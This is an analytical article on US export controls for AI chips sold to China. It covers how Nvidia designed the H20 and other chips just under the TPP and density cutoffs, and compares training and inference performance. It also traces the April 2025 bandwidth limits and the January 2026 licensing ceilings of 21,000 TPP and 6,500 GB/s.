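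The L2 appears to be a slower L4. It has the same amount of memory but does 193 trillion 8-bit operations per second instead of 242.5 trillion, about 20% fewer.

Nvidia later used only the second method, slowing the tensor cores, on a gaming card, the RTX 5090D from early 2025. The card has as many ordinary cores as the RTX 5090, which scores about 6,700. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 D Full Specs* lists 593.8 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,750. Slowing only the tensor cores reduces AI performance but leaves most of the gaming hardware unchanged, so it suits Nvidia's gaming customers better than the cuts to the RTX 4090D.

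### Why the dies stayed large

The H20 and the L20 use far more silicon than their speed requires. As with the A30, the idle silicon counts towards the chip's area and so lowers its density. If BIS counted only the H20's working groups of cores, 78 out of 144, the area would be about 441 square millimetres and the density about 5.4. The L20's density would be about 4.9 on the same basis. Both chips would then meet the lower threshold, a TPP of 1600 and a density of 3.2.

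It is possible to work out how large each die had to be:

H20: 2,368 ÷ 3.2 = 740 square millimetres

L20: 1,912 ÷ 3.2 = 598 square millimetres

The H20's die is 74 square millimetres larger than the minimum needed to stay below the density limit of 3.2, and the L20's is only 11 larger. Nvidia could not have moved either design to a much smaller, cheaper die without slowing it further. The L2's density of 5.25 is well above that limit, so only its low performance score keeps it outside the rule.

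A chip with a die the size of the H20's is uncontrolled if it scores below 2400. The limit is 1,949 for the L20's die size and 1600 for the L2's. All three chips score within 4% of their limits, so Nvidia gave up almost no performance beyond what the rule required.

Nvidia could have sold a chip with twice the H20's arithmetic speed if it had been willing to notify BIS. An H100 slowed to just under 4800 would have a density of 5.90, just below the 5.92 cutoff, so it would have met only a lower line and fallen under the notification procedure. Nvidia probably did not build one because the government could have objected to any shipment, and would have been more likely to object to a chip so obviously designed around the upper lines.

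### What the H20 kept

Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed by 85% compared with the H100, but it gave the chip more memory and made that memory faster. The H20's speed, memory size and link bandwidth appear in arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023), and the H100's figures in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*:

| | H100 SXM | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, trillions | 989 | 148 |
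| Memory, GB | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Chip-to-chip links, GB/s | 900 | 900 |

The 2023 rule did not limit the size or speed of a chip's memory, and BIS had just dropped its limit on the bandwidth of links between chips. The H20 kept the H100's full link bandwidth, although an early report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*, had predicted that Nvidia would slow the new chips' links as well as their arithmetic.

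The H20 is thus the reverse of the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic and lost more than half its link bandwidth. To use its full arithmetic capacity, an H100 has to do about 295 operations for every byte it reads from memory, while an H20 has to do only 37. The H20 therefore suits work limited by memory bandwidth, such as running trained language models, better than work limited by arithmetic. Patel and colleagues expected it to run such models over 20% faster than the H100.

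### Raimondo's warning

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo responded on 2 December 2023, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, that if a company redesigned a chip around "a particular cut line" in a way that enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) also quotes her complaining that BIS had a budget of only $200 million, about the cost of a few fighter jets. In the same speech, she asked chip companies to adopt the government's national security goal as their own, according to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*.

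Taken literally, her warning would have made the cutoffs almost useless to exporters. Companies calculate a chip's score to know in advance whether they may sell it. If a score just below the cutoff is itself a reason for new controls, they have to guess how far below the cutoff is safe.

Nine days later Raimondo sounded more accommodating. In a Reuters interview carried in Cyprus Mail's *US in talks with Nvidia about AI chip sales to China* (2023), she said that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most of them would have commercial uses. She said the US could not allow the sale of chips with the "highest processing power", which would let China train its most advanced models. She had spoken to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had asked her to tell Nvidia the rules. The same day she told Bloomberg that her department was examining the three new chips and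 looked at "every spec of every new chip", according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Is Looking Into AI Chips Nvidia Makes for China, Raimondo Says* (2023).

The two statements are compatible if the test was whether a chip could train the most advanced models, rather than how close it came to a cutoff. But BIS never published such a test. It also didn't restrict the H20 the next day, although it could have done so quickly by sending Nvidia a letter, as the government had in August 2022. Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025.

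### The April 2024 corrections

When BIS published corrections to the October rule in April 2024, it reprinted all of ECCN 3A090 and left the four lines and the definitions of TPP and performance density unchanged. The only correction it listed for the entry itself was removing a reference to "Note 4", a note that officials had deleted from a draft before the October rule came out.

The changes around the entry mattered more, though mainly to sellers of chips that met a line:

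- A seller notifying BIS of an export now had to state the chip's TPP and performance density, and to attach a data sheet or similar document showing what the chip was designed for and how the company marketed it.
- BIS extended the control to computers containing chips that met only a lower line, which it had left out by mistake.
- BIS would decide licence applications for China case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, unless they involved data-centre chips that met an upper line.

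None of this affected the H20, L20 or L2. The RTX 4090D also stayed outside the entry, but its status depended on the phrase "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, noted that BIS had still not defined the phrase. With a performance density of 7.73, the card would need a full licence if BIS decided the phrase applied to it.

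Some reporters thought the corrections had banned the RTX 4090D and the H20 because the document mentioned a limit of 70 "weighted TeraFLOPS" and the two chips' listed speeds were 73.5 and 74 teraflops. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) corrected its story after Nvidia explained that the limit applied to whole computers and was not new. The listed speeds also weren't comparable to the limit, which is for adjusted peak performance (APP). APP counts 64-bit operations, and the RTX 4090D does only 1.15 trillion of those per second.

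In the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 press release, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access*, Alan Estevez said it was imperative to "continually assess and update our regulations". Officials had known about the new chips for almost five months by then, so they probably chose to leave the cutoffs unchanged.

### "Whack-a-chip"

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that better numbers would not have helped, because performance cutoffs lead to a cycle. Manufacturers want to keep their Chinese customers, so they build chips slightly below the cutoff. Chinese companies use better software to train strong models on these chips. The government then tightens the rule, and the manufacturers start again. They think lowering the TPP limit would cost American companies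 a great deal and leave the government with the same problem.

Their main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024 along with its training code. Tencent stated in the documentation that it had trained the model on H20s. The researchers found that the code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a method of direct communication that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. These features rule out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards, but they do not distinguish an H20 from an A100 or an H100, so the H20 claim depends on Tencent's own statement. The think tank IFP is more cautious and writes that Tencent "may have used" H20s.

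Gupta and his co-authors also explain how Tencent got so much out of slower chips. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parts on any given piece of text, so it needs less arithmetic than its size suggests. Tencent trained it largely with 16-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 32-bit ones, and used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software to spread the model's data over many chips. The H20's 96 gigabytes of memory also helped. The researchers think this memory spared Tencent a common workaround in which a chip processes its training examples in several smaller batches.

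Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a company can train a strong model on chips below the lines. It is weaker evidence that the lines are futile, because the researchers don't estimate how long the training took, what it cost or what Tencent could have done with H100s. Anyone can download all the rival models they name, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, so the comparison gives little evidence of how Hunyuan-Large measured up to the best closed American models of the time. American companies can also use the same software methods on faster chips.

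The paper also gives a misleading figure for the H20, putting it at three-quarters of the H100's performance. It cites an article from the hardware site Wccftech whose headline gives a 28% reduction. The H20 has 15% of the H100's performance in the arithmetic that the rule measures. A chip with three-quarters of the H100's performance would score almost 11,900, far over the upper line.

The paper also describes Chinese use of chips above the cutoffs. Tencent's researchers reported using A100s for one model and eight H100s for another in 2024. The paper lists stockpiling, smuggling and rented computers as possible ways that Chinese companies get access to such chips. Moving a cutoff would not stop any of these, and neither would basing the rule on something other than performance.

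### A line working as designed

Supporters of the cutoffs can reply that a chip built just under a cutoff shows the rule is working as designed. BIS chose numbers so that companies could keep selling whatever fell below them, and Raimondo's remark that Nvidia "should" sell AI chips to China fits this view. Any cutoff will have products just below it, so the important question is how much a manufacturer had to give up to get there.

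By that measure, the 2023 rule was much stronger than its predecessor. The A800 and H800 kept the full TPP of the chips they were based on, while the H20 has 85% less TPP than the H100. IFP estimates that a company can combine about 2,700 H20s before breaching the separate control on Chinese supercomputers, and that training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on that many would have taken at least four months. At the same share of peak speed, 2,700 H100s would have taken about 18 days. The real gap is probably smaller, since the H20's fast memory and links let it run closer to its peak. IFP thinks Tencent more likely used a larger system and broke the supercomputer rule.

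So the claim that performance cutoffs are futile is wrong about arithmetic speed, where the limit left Nvidia's customers with much slower chips. The prediction that manufacturers would keep designing chips up to the limit has held up well, and the RTX 5090D is an example. The reply doesn't apply to the H20's memory, which is faster than the H100's, because BIS set no limit on memory bandwidth. IFP proposed closing this gap by adding memory bandwidth to the rule as a third measure, alongside TPP and performance density.

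## 2025: how much capability the cutoffs deny in training and in inference

The cutoffs deny Chinese buyers the difference in capability between the best restricted chip and the best uncontrolled one. Until April 2025, the H20 was the best uncontrolled chip for most AI work. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, so how much a buyer lost by using it depended on the task.

### 3.3, 6.7 or 9.9 times

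Published figures for the margin vary widely, partly because analysts divide by different numbers. The H100 scores 15,830, which gives:

15,830 ÷ 4800 = 3.3 (compared with the best-known cutoff)

15,830 ÷ 2,368 = 6.7 (compared with the H20)

15,830 ÷ 1600 = 9.9 (compared with the lowest TPP cutoff)

The comparison with the H20 is the most useful for a buyer because both chips were real products. Uncontrolled single-die chips could score up to just under 2400, so dividing by 4800 understates how strong the controls were, and dividing by 1600 overstates it.

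IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H100 and its successor, the H200, at almost 10 times the current thresholds, based on the 1600 cutoff. It also calls the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20. The correct figure is 6.7, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100. The lower figure may come from calculating how much more powerful the H200 is than the H20, which gives 5.7.

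IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* uses the same baseline and puts the B30A, a proposed chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, at more than 18 times the thresholds. The chip would be only about six times the 4800 cutoff.

The size of the gap also depends on the number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025, scores 23.6 times as high as the H20. The B300 gets its highest score from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20 can't do. According to IFP, most AI training probably didn't yet use 4-bit arithmetic in December 2025. IFP puts the B300's 4-bit speed at three times its 8-bit speed, so its score at 8 bits would be a third lower, or about 16 times the H20's.

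### A training run on uncontrolled chips

A worked example shows what the margin means in practice. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. This is about three times the level at which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of 2023 and 2024. Suppose also that the chips average 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so each H100 would do:

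989.4 trillion × 0.4 × 7.776 million = 3.08 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing 3 × 10²⁵ by this number gives about 9,750 chips. The same calculation for other chips, with the manufacturer's power ratings, gives:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, trillions | Chips needed | Rated power per chip, watts | Total power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989 | 9,750 | 700 | 6.8 |
| A100 | 312 | 30,900 | 400 | 12.4 |
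| H20 | 148 | 65,200 | 400 | 26.1 |
| V100 | 125 | 77,200 | 300 | 23.1 |

The company would need 6.7 times as many H20s as H100s. If it could get only 9,750 H20s, the training would take about 20 months instead of three.

The 40% assumption is probably too low for the H20, whose fast memory and links should let it run closer to its peak. For Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, IFP used a range of 40% to 90% of peak speed, though it thought the true figure was much closer to 40%. At 90%, the company would need only about 29,000 H20s.

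On the other hand, a larger system is harder to run. If chips in both systems fail at the same rate, the H20 system would have 6.7 times as many failures. It would also need more servers, cables and floor space. But developers already manage systems of roughly this size. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

Electricity adds little to the cost. Running at rated power for 90 days, the H100s would use about 15 gigawatt-hours and the H20s about 56. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $1.5 million against $5.6 million. Even over four years of continuous use the difference would be about $67 million. (These figures are rough, because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, a chip's rated power is neither its average nor its peak consumption.)

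The chips themselves cost far more. Nvidia doesn't usually publish prices for its best chips, but IFP put the average price of an H20 at roughly $12,000. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. This implies that an H200 offers twice as much per dollar as an H20 and costs about $40,000. The company would need as many H200s as H100s:

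H20: 65,200 × $12,000 = $782 million

H200: 9,750 × $40,000 = $390 million

On these estimates, the company pays about twice as much for the same arithmetic. The extra cost would be somewhat higher compared with H100s, which have less memory than H200s and should be cheaper.

The margin per dollar is much smaller than the margin per chip because Nvidia charged less for the slower chip. IFP argued in December 2025 that performance per dollar is the better measure because a buyer can connect as many chips as it needs. But Nvidia could change the margin per dollar by changing its prices. To match the H200 per dollar, an H20 would have to cost about $6,000. Chinese companies were willing to pay twice that, presumably because they valued the H20's memory as well as its arithmetic.

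### A bar or a surcharge

The cutoffs mainly raise the cost of a single training run. By spending a few hundred million dollars more, a company could do on H20s the same training that an American company did on H100s.

Several Chinese companies could afford the training run above. By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips, according to IFP. The run would use 5% of them. Smaller companies could afford smaller runs. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. Matching that speed with H20s would take about 13,700 chips, which would cost $164 million.

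BIS had such well-resourced buyers in mind when it set the lower cutoffs in 2023, which covered chips such as the A30. The training run in the example would take about 58,500 A30s, only 10% fewer than the number of H20s. The H20 also reads its memory four times as fast and, unlike the A30, can exchange data over NVLink with more than one other chip. BIS's reason for covering the A30 therefore applied at least as well to the H20, which fell just below the cutoffs.

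Chip supply is a limit as well as money. DeepSeek's chief executive, whom IFP quotes, said that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the bans on advanced chips. Nvidia could sell every chip it made, and an H20 uses a die as large as an H100's. Matching an H100's arithmetic performance with H20s takes 6.7 times as many dies and eight times as much fast memory. Some of those dies may have had too many defects for an H100, but supplying China with unlimited H20s would still have meant making fewer chips for everyone else.

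For China as a whole, the margin therefore worked partly as a limit on quantity. Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024, which together have the arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s. IFP describes the order of 1.3 million H20s as more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip system in Memphis, but this compares the number of chips. In arithmetic speed, the order was about equal to 200,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus, and it was split among three companies.

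The closest thing to a legal bar was a separate rule on Chinese supercomputers. IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach the rule's limit for 32-bit arithmetic, so the system of 65,200 would have about 24 times the performance allowed. This calculation uses the H20's speed in TF32, a shortened format that Nvidia's tensor cores use in place of ordinary 32-bit numbers. If only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic counts, the limit rises to about 4,500 chips, which the system would still far exceed.

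The supercomputer rule applies to computing power within 41,600 cubic feet, and IFP estimates that 2,700 H20s at normal spacing take up about 15,300 cubic feet. On a literal reading, an operator could perhaps comply by spreading its servers over almost three times as much space. Otherwise, staying under the limit would have meant dividing the 1.3 million chips among nearly 500 separate systems, which IFP thought unlikely.

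Whether making training more expensive is enough depends on the aim of the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the US effort since 2018 as an attempt to sustain the American lead and slow China down. Doubling the cost of training serves that aim, even if it can't keep a determined company from training a particular model.

### Prefill and decoding

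The comparison changes for inference, which means running a trained model. To answer a question, a language model first reads the prompt (prefill) and then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding).

During prefill, the chip has the whole prompt and can process all the tokens together. It loads each of the model's parameters from memory once and uses it for every token, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. AMD notes that a single request can use all of a chip's computing power at this stage.

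During decoding, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip generates them one at a time. For every new token, it has to load all the parameters (or, in a mixture of experts, those it needs), along with stored results from the earlier text. It does very little arithmetic with each number it loads, so the speed of the memory limits how fast it can generate tokens.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, which fills 70 gigabytes and fits on either chip. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total. At peak speed, an H100 does this arithmetic in 0.07 milliseconds and an H20 in 0.47. But loading the parameters takes much longer:

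H100: 70 ÷ 3,350 = 20.9 milliseconds per token

H20: 70 ÷ 4,000 = 17.5 milliseconds per token

The H20 therefore decodes about 19% faster, even though its arithmetic is far slower. For a whole exchange, the result depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 2,000 tokens, answer of 500 | 10.6 seconds | 9.7 seconds |
| Prompt of 10,000 tokens, answer of 100 | 2.8 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

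The H20 is faster unless the prompt is more than about eight times as long as the answer. It would suit a model that reasons at length before answering a short question, but not one that summarises long documents in a few lines.

These figures are for one user at a time. A company serving many users can load each parameter once and use it for all of them, which makes decoding more like prefill. The H20 loses its advantage here at about 44 simultaneous requests, when its arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The H100 doesn't reach that bottleneck until several hundred. However, each request needs its own stored results, and AMD warns that a large number of requests takes a massive amount of memory. After loading the model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for them and the H100 only 10.

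### The case against the H20

In April 2025, IFP argued that BIS should stop H20 sales because the chips are valuable for inference. It relied on the estimate by Patel and colleagues that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The calculation above suggests that their estimate is about right for decoding with few users, but not for inference in general.

IFP's main argument was that inference had become part of developing a model as well as using it. Developers now use existing models to generate training data for new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the successful ones, so generating the attempts takes much of the computing power. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also give better answers when given more computing power for inference.

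This matters for the margin. Suppose that an H100 system spends half of its time decoding attempts and half on ordinary training. If memory sets the pace of the decoding, an equal number of H20s would take:

0.5 ÷ 1.19 + 0.5 × 6.7 = 3.8 times as long

If decoding takes 80% of the time, the H20s need only twice as long. This is the most favourable case for the H20, because developers often produce many attempts at once, which makes speed depend more on arithmetic. Still, a margin of 6.7 is too high for any training method that does a lot of decoding with few requests at a time.

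The usual objection to stopping such sales is that Chinese buyers would turn to Huawei. IFP replied that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, would reportedly reach only about 60% of the H100's performance in inference. IFP also thought that Huawei might have enough parts, many of them obtained in violation of US controls, to make only around a million 910Cs. Under US regulations, foreign availability counts against a control only if the foreign product is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity. IFP argued that the 910C did not meet the quantity condition.

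The rules also treated memory inconsistently. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor in an H20 or an H100. As Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, the control covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, but not memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company could therefore buy the stacks inside an H20 but not by themselves.

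IFP suggested adding memory bandwidth to the rule as another score. It also suggested restricting any data-centre chip that contains memory BIS already controls when sold separately. The second option would be simpler because BIS could reuse its existing limit, but it would be harder to adjust later.

### The April 2025 letter

Nvidia disclosed shortly afterwards that the government had told it a licence was required to export the H20 to China. The government's stated concern was that buyers would use the chips in supercomputers, which was also IFP's legal argument. BIS did not change the four lines in ECCN 3A090. As in August 2022, the government acted by letter and used an existing chip as the reference. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two.

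The government didn't publish numbers, but the Financial Times reported the limits that Intel had given its Chinese customers. A chip would need a licence if it had any of the following:

- a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second
- an input and output bandwidth of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second
- a total of at least 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two together

The H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, almost three times the limit. Its links run at 900 GB/s, or about 1,030 GB/s with the connection to the host computer, which is within the limit for links. But if Nvidia had kept them at full speed, the limit on memory and link bandwidth combined would have left only about 670 GB/s for memory. The 70-billion-parameter model above would then produce fewer than 10 tokens per second, compared with 57 on the original H20. With slower links and memory bandwidth just under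 1,400 GB/s, it would produce 20.

These limits are less closely tied to the H20 than the 2022 cutoffs were to the A100. They are so far below the H20's memory speed that Nvidia couldn't have complied by slowing the memory slightly. The L20 was still well within them, since its memory reaches only 864 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia again designed a product just below a limit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia's new RTX 6000D for China had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, 0.1% under the reported cutoff of 1,400. The near match supports the figures the Financial Times reported.

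Later in 2025 the administration announced that it would approve sales of the H20, but by December it had approved only limited quantities, according to IFP. By then Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

### Designing a chip for the rule

The H20 is a slowed-down version of an existing chip. Ning and Wentzlaff of Princeton University showed in 2025 that a company could do better by designing a new chip around the rule. They identified which chip features the rules limit, then explored many compliant designs and estimated how fast each would run a language model, without building any of them. *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, introduced a tool for evaluating hypothetical chips in this way and describes it as fast and accurate.

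The best compliant designs were 4% faster in prefill and 27% faster in decoding than a restricted chip. The prefill result suggests that the restricted chip was close to the 4800 cutoff, like the A100, because a chip that scores less than 4800 couldn't keep up with an H100 in prefill, where arithmetic speed matters most. The larger gain in decoding is consistent with the rule not limiting memory bandwidth, which designers can still increase when they can't add arithmetic speed.

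These results cover only inference, and only for hypothetical chip designs. They don't show that anyone could make such a chip at a reasonable price. But the H20, which was on the market, supports the same conclusion because it outperforms the H100 in decoding.

Ning's thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), observes that the current rules conflict with how engineers normally design chips. Engineers try to get the most performance out of the least silicon, while the density test favors large dies like the H20's.

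Ning and Wentzlaff got a 42-fold gain in precision by combining theoretical speed with other design features. That is a best case, but Nvidia's products show why TPP alone predicts so little. The H20's TPP is 24% higher than the L20's, but its memory is 4.6 times as fast. The two chips should be fairly close in prefill, while the H20 should be several times faster in decoding. Until April 2025, the rules treated them identically.

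Ning and Wentzlaff propose replacing the data-centre marketing test with limits on specified chip features. The RTX 4090 and the L40S would then have the same status unless their hardware differed in one of those features.

Such a rule would be harder to avoid, because a manufacturer can change its marketing more easily than its chips. But if the limits had to be part of the die, Nvidia might no longer be able to save money by using one die design for both gaming and server cards. Regulators would also have to limit features that games don't need. Memory bandwidth is a doubtful candidate, since the RTX 5090, a gaming card, reaches about 1,790 gigabytes per second, well above the limit reported for the April 2025 letter.

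## 2026: a ceiling of 21,000 for China and the cutoffs as they stand

Until the end of 2025, every performance cutoff BIS had published for AI chips marked where controls began. In January 2026, BIS published two numbers that instead mark how powerful a chip can be before BIS stops considering its sale to China.

The policy began with two products. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 in China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a summary on JD Supra, a website for law-firm publications. Five weeks later BIS wrote the policy into the regulations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether to license a chip for China or Macau if it has both of the following:

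- a TPP of less than 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second

BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications, and it still does for chips that reach either ceiling.

The ceilings don't affect which chips need a licence. The four lines in ECCN 3A090 still decide that. An H200 needs a licence for China because its TPP is above 4800, and the ceilings only make BIS more likely to grant one. The main data-centre chips now compare as follows:

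| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L20 | 1,912 | 864 | Not needed |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2,039 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 15,830 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumed refusal |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | about 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

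### Where 21,000 comes from

The MI325X does 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to AMD's specifications:

1,307.4 × 16 = 20,918

This is 0.4% below the ceiling. The 4800 cutoff is 4% below the A100, a chip officials wanted to stop, while 21,000 is just above a chip they wanted to let through. The H200 did not affect the exact number, since a ceiling of 16,000 would have let it through.

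The evidence for the reference chips is better here than for the earlier cutoffs. BIS names the H200 and the MI325X in the rule as examples of chips it covers, whereas it never mentioned the A100 when it introduced the 4800 cutoff. It doesn't give either chip's score or explain how it rounded the scores. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the limits as roughly at the level of the two chips.

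Officials seem to have rounded differently this time. The cutoffs of 2022 and 2023 all become round numbers when divided by 16, but 21,000 becomes 1,312.5. The simplest explanation is that officials rounded the MI325X's TPP up to the next thousand. The memory ceiling of 6,500 fits the same pattern. A chip has to be below the limit, so 6,000 would have excluded the MI325X, and 6,500 is the next multiple of 500.

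The two ceilings are also harder to avoid than the two conditions of 2022, which Nvidia escaped by slowing only the links. A chip now has to be below both ceilings to get the more lenient review. BIS adopted memory bandwidth as a measure, as IFP had proposed, but used it only to decide how to review license applications and did not add it to the cutoffs in ECCN 3A090.

### The conditions

A chip below the ceilings qualifies for case-by-case review only if the exporter also certifies that:

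- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users
- total exports of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received
- the buyer is not a military or weapons user, and will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment

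BIS measures the second condition in TPP. Because both totals are for the same product, the condition amounts to one chip for China for every two sold in the United States. That could still be a lot of computing power, since about 195,000 H200s would match the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered by April 2025.

The cap also discourages companies from designing chips for China that score just under the ceiling. The H200's TPP is 25% below 21,000, which in principle leaves Nvidia room to build a faster chip. But the cap is half of a chip's American sales, so it would be zero for a chip made only for China, like the H20. BIS's summary of the rule also limits the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, although the list of certifications doesn't include this condition.

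Exporters normally calculate a chip's score from its advertised speed, but under this policy a laboratory must confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory size stated in the application. The test must take place in the United States, and the policy covers only exports from there, so a chip made in Taiwan has to go to the United States before it can go to China. BIS set no limit on link bandwidth, but it can consider it when deciding on an application.

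Under the rule, BIS reviews a Chinese company's application for H200s case by case if the chips are for a data centre in China, but applies a presumption of denial if the data centre is in another country. BIS expected the new policy to bring in only about 100 more applications a year.

### How far behind the permitted chips are

How much the January rule gives away depends on how fast the best chips improve. To measure this, Del Sozzo and colleagues, a group at MIT, collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre chips, from the first models of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They plotted the logarithm of each chip's theoretical speed against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the average growth rate. For dense 16-bit arithmetic, the rate was 62.3% a year. The doubling time follows from this:

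ln 2 ÷ ln 1.623 = 0.693 ÷ 0.484 = 1.43 years

The fastest chips of each year improved slightly faster, doubling every 1.32 years.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found slower growth of 36% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, or a doubling about every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Epoch AI's wider selection of 170 devices, many of them rarely used for AI, and partly to its separate treatment of tensor cores, which they count together with ordinary cores because the two compete for space on the die.

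That choice is reasonable for measuring past progress but makes the trend a less certain guide to the future. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold, a jump that would be hard to repeat. Between the A100 in 2020 and the B300 in 2025, 16-bit speed rose about 48% a year, from 312 to 2,250 trillion operations per second.

TPP grew faster than that because the B300's 4-bit arithmetic gives the chip a score of 56,000. That is 11.2 times the A100's score, almost exactly what a doubling time of 1.43 years predicts over five years.

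Del Sozzo and colleagues then compared the B300 with the best Nvidia chip that a Chinese buyer could get. Under the 2023 lines this was the H20, and under the new policy it is the H200:

56,000 ÷ 2,368 = 23.6

56,000 ÷ 15,830 = 3.54

The gap of 3.54 is the same as the one calculated for the 2022 rule, because the H800, which that rule allowed, has the same TPP as the H200. But the 3.54 figure probably understates how lenient the 2022 rule was. If the rule had stayed in force, Nvidia could have sold China a B300 with slower links, and there would have been no gap in TPP.

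The second figure is a little too high for some purposes. At 8 or 16 bits the B300 scores 36,000, only 2.3 times the H200's score. The study also covers only Nvidia's exportable chips, and using AMD's MI325X instead lowers the ratio to 2.7, even with 4-bit arithmetic included.

Both gaps assume that the controls work, as Del Sozzo and colleagues acknowledge. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly a million chips, have reached China anyway. Its public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, because many servers pass through other countries. Some of these are ordinary servers that need no licence, but servers that arrived from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests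 they contain AI chips. If the estimate is right, some Chinese companies already have chips well above the H200's level, though presumably at a higher price and without support from Nvidia.

### Why a fixed line falls further behind

With a fixed cutoff, the gap grows at the same rate as the best chips:

gap after *t* years = gap today × 1.62ᵗ

The performance of Nvidia's best chip rose from 7.5 times the 4800 cutoff in 2024 to 11.7 times in 2025, so the gap widened without BIS tightening the rule.

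The H20 has a lower TPP than the A100, which was released in 2020, so in 2025 a company limited to uncontrolled chips was at least five years behind in arithmetic speed. If the cutoff stays fixed, that lag grows by a year every year. The H200 matches the highest TPP Nvidia offered until the B200 arrived in 2024, so allowing its sale cut the lag to about a year.

By this measure the January rule was a large concession. The H200's score is 6.7 times the H20's, and chips take 3.9 years to improve that much at the rate in the MIT study. But the 21,000 ceiling is also fixed, so unless BIS raises it, the gap will widen again with every new generation of chips.

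Memory bandwidth grows much more slowly, by about 23% a year in the same study, so a fixed memory limit stays current longer than a fixed TPP limit. The B300 exceeds the TPP ceiling by a factor of 2.7 but the memory ceiling by a factor of only 1.2. The January rule therefore allows China chips that are much closer to the best American ones in decoding, where memory bandwidth limits speed, than in TPP.

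### Should the lines move?

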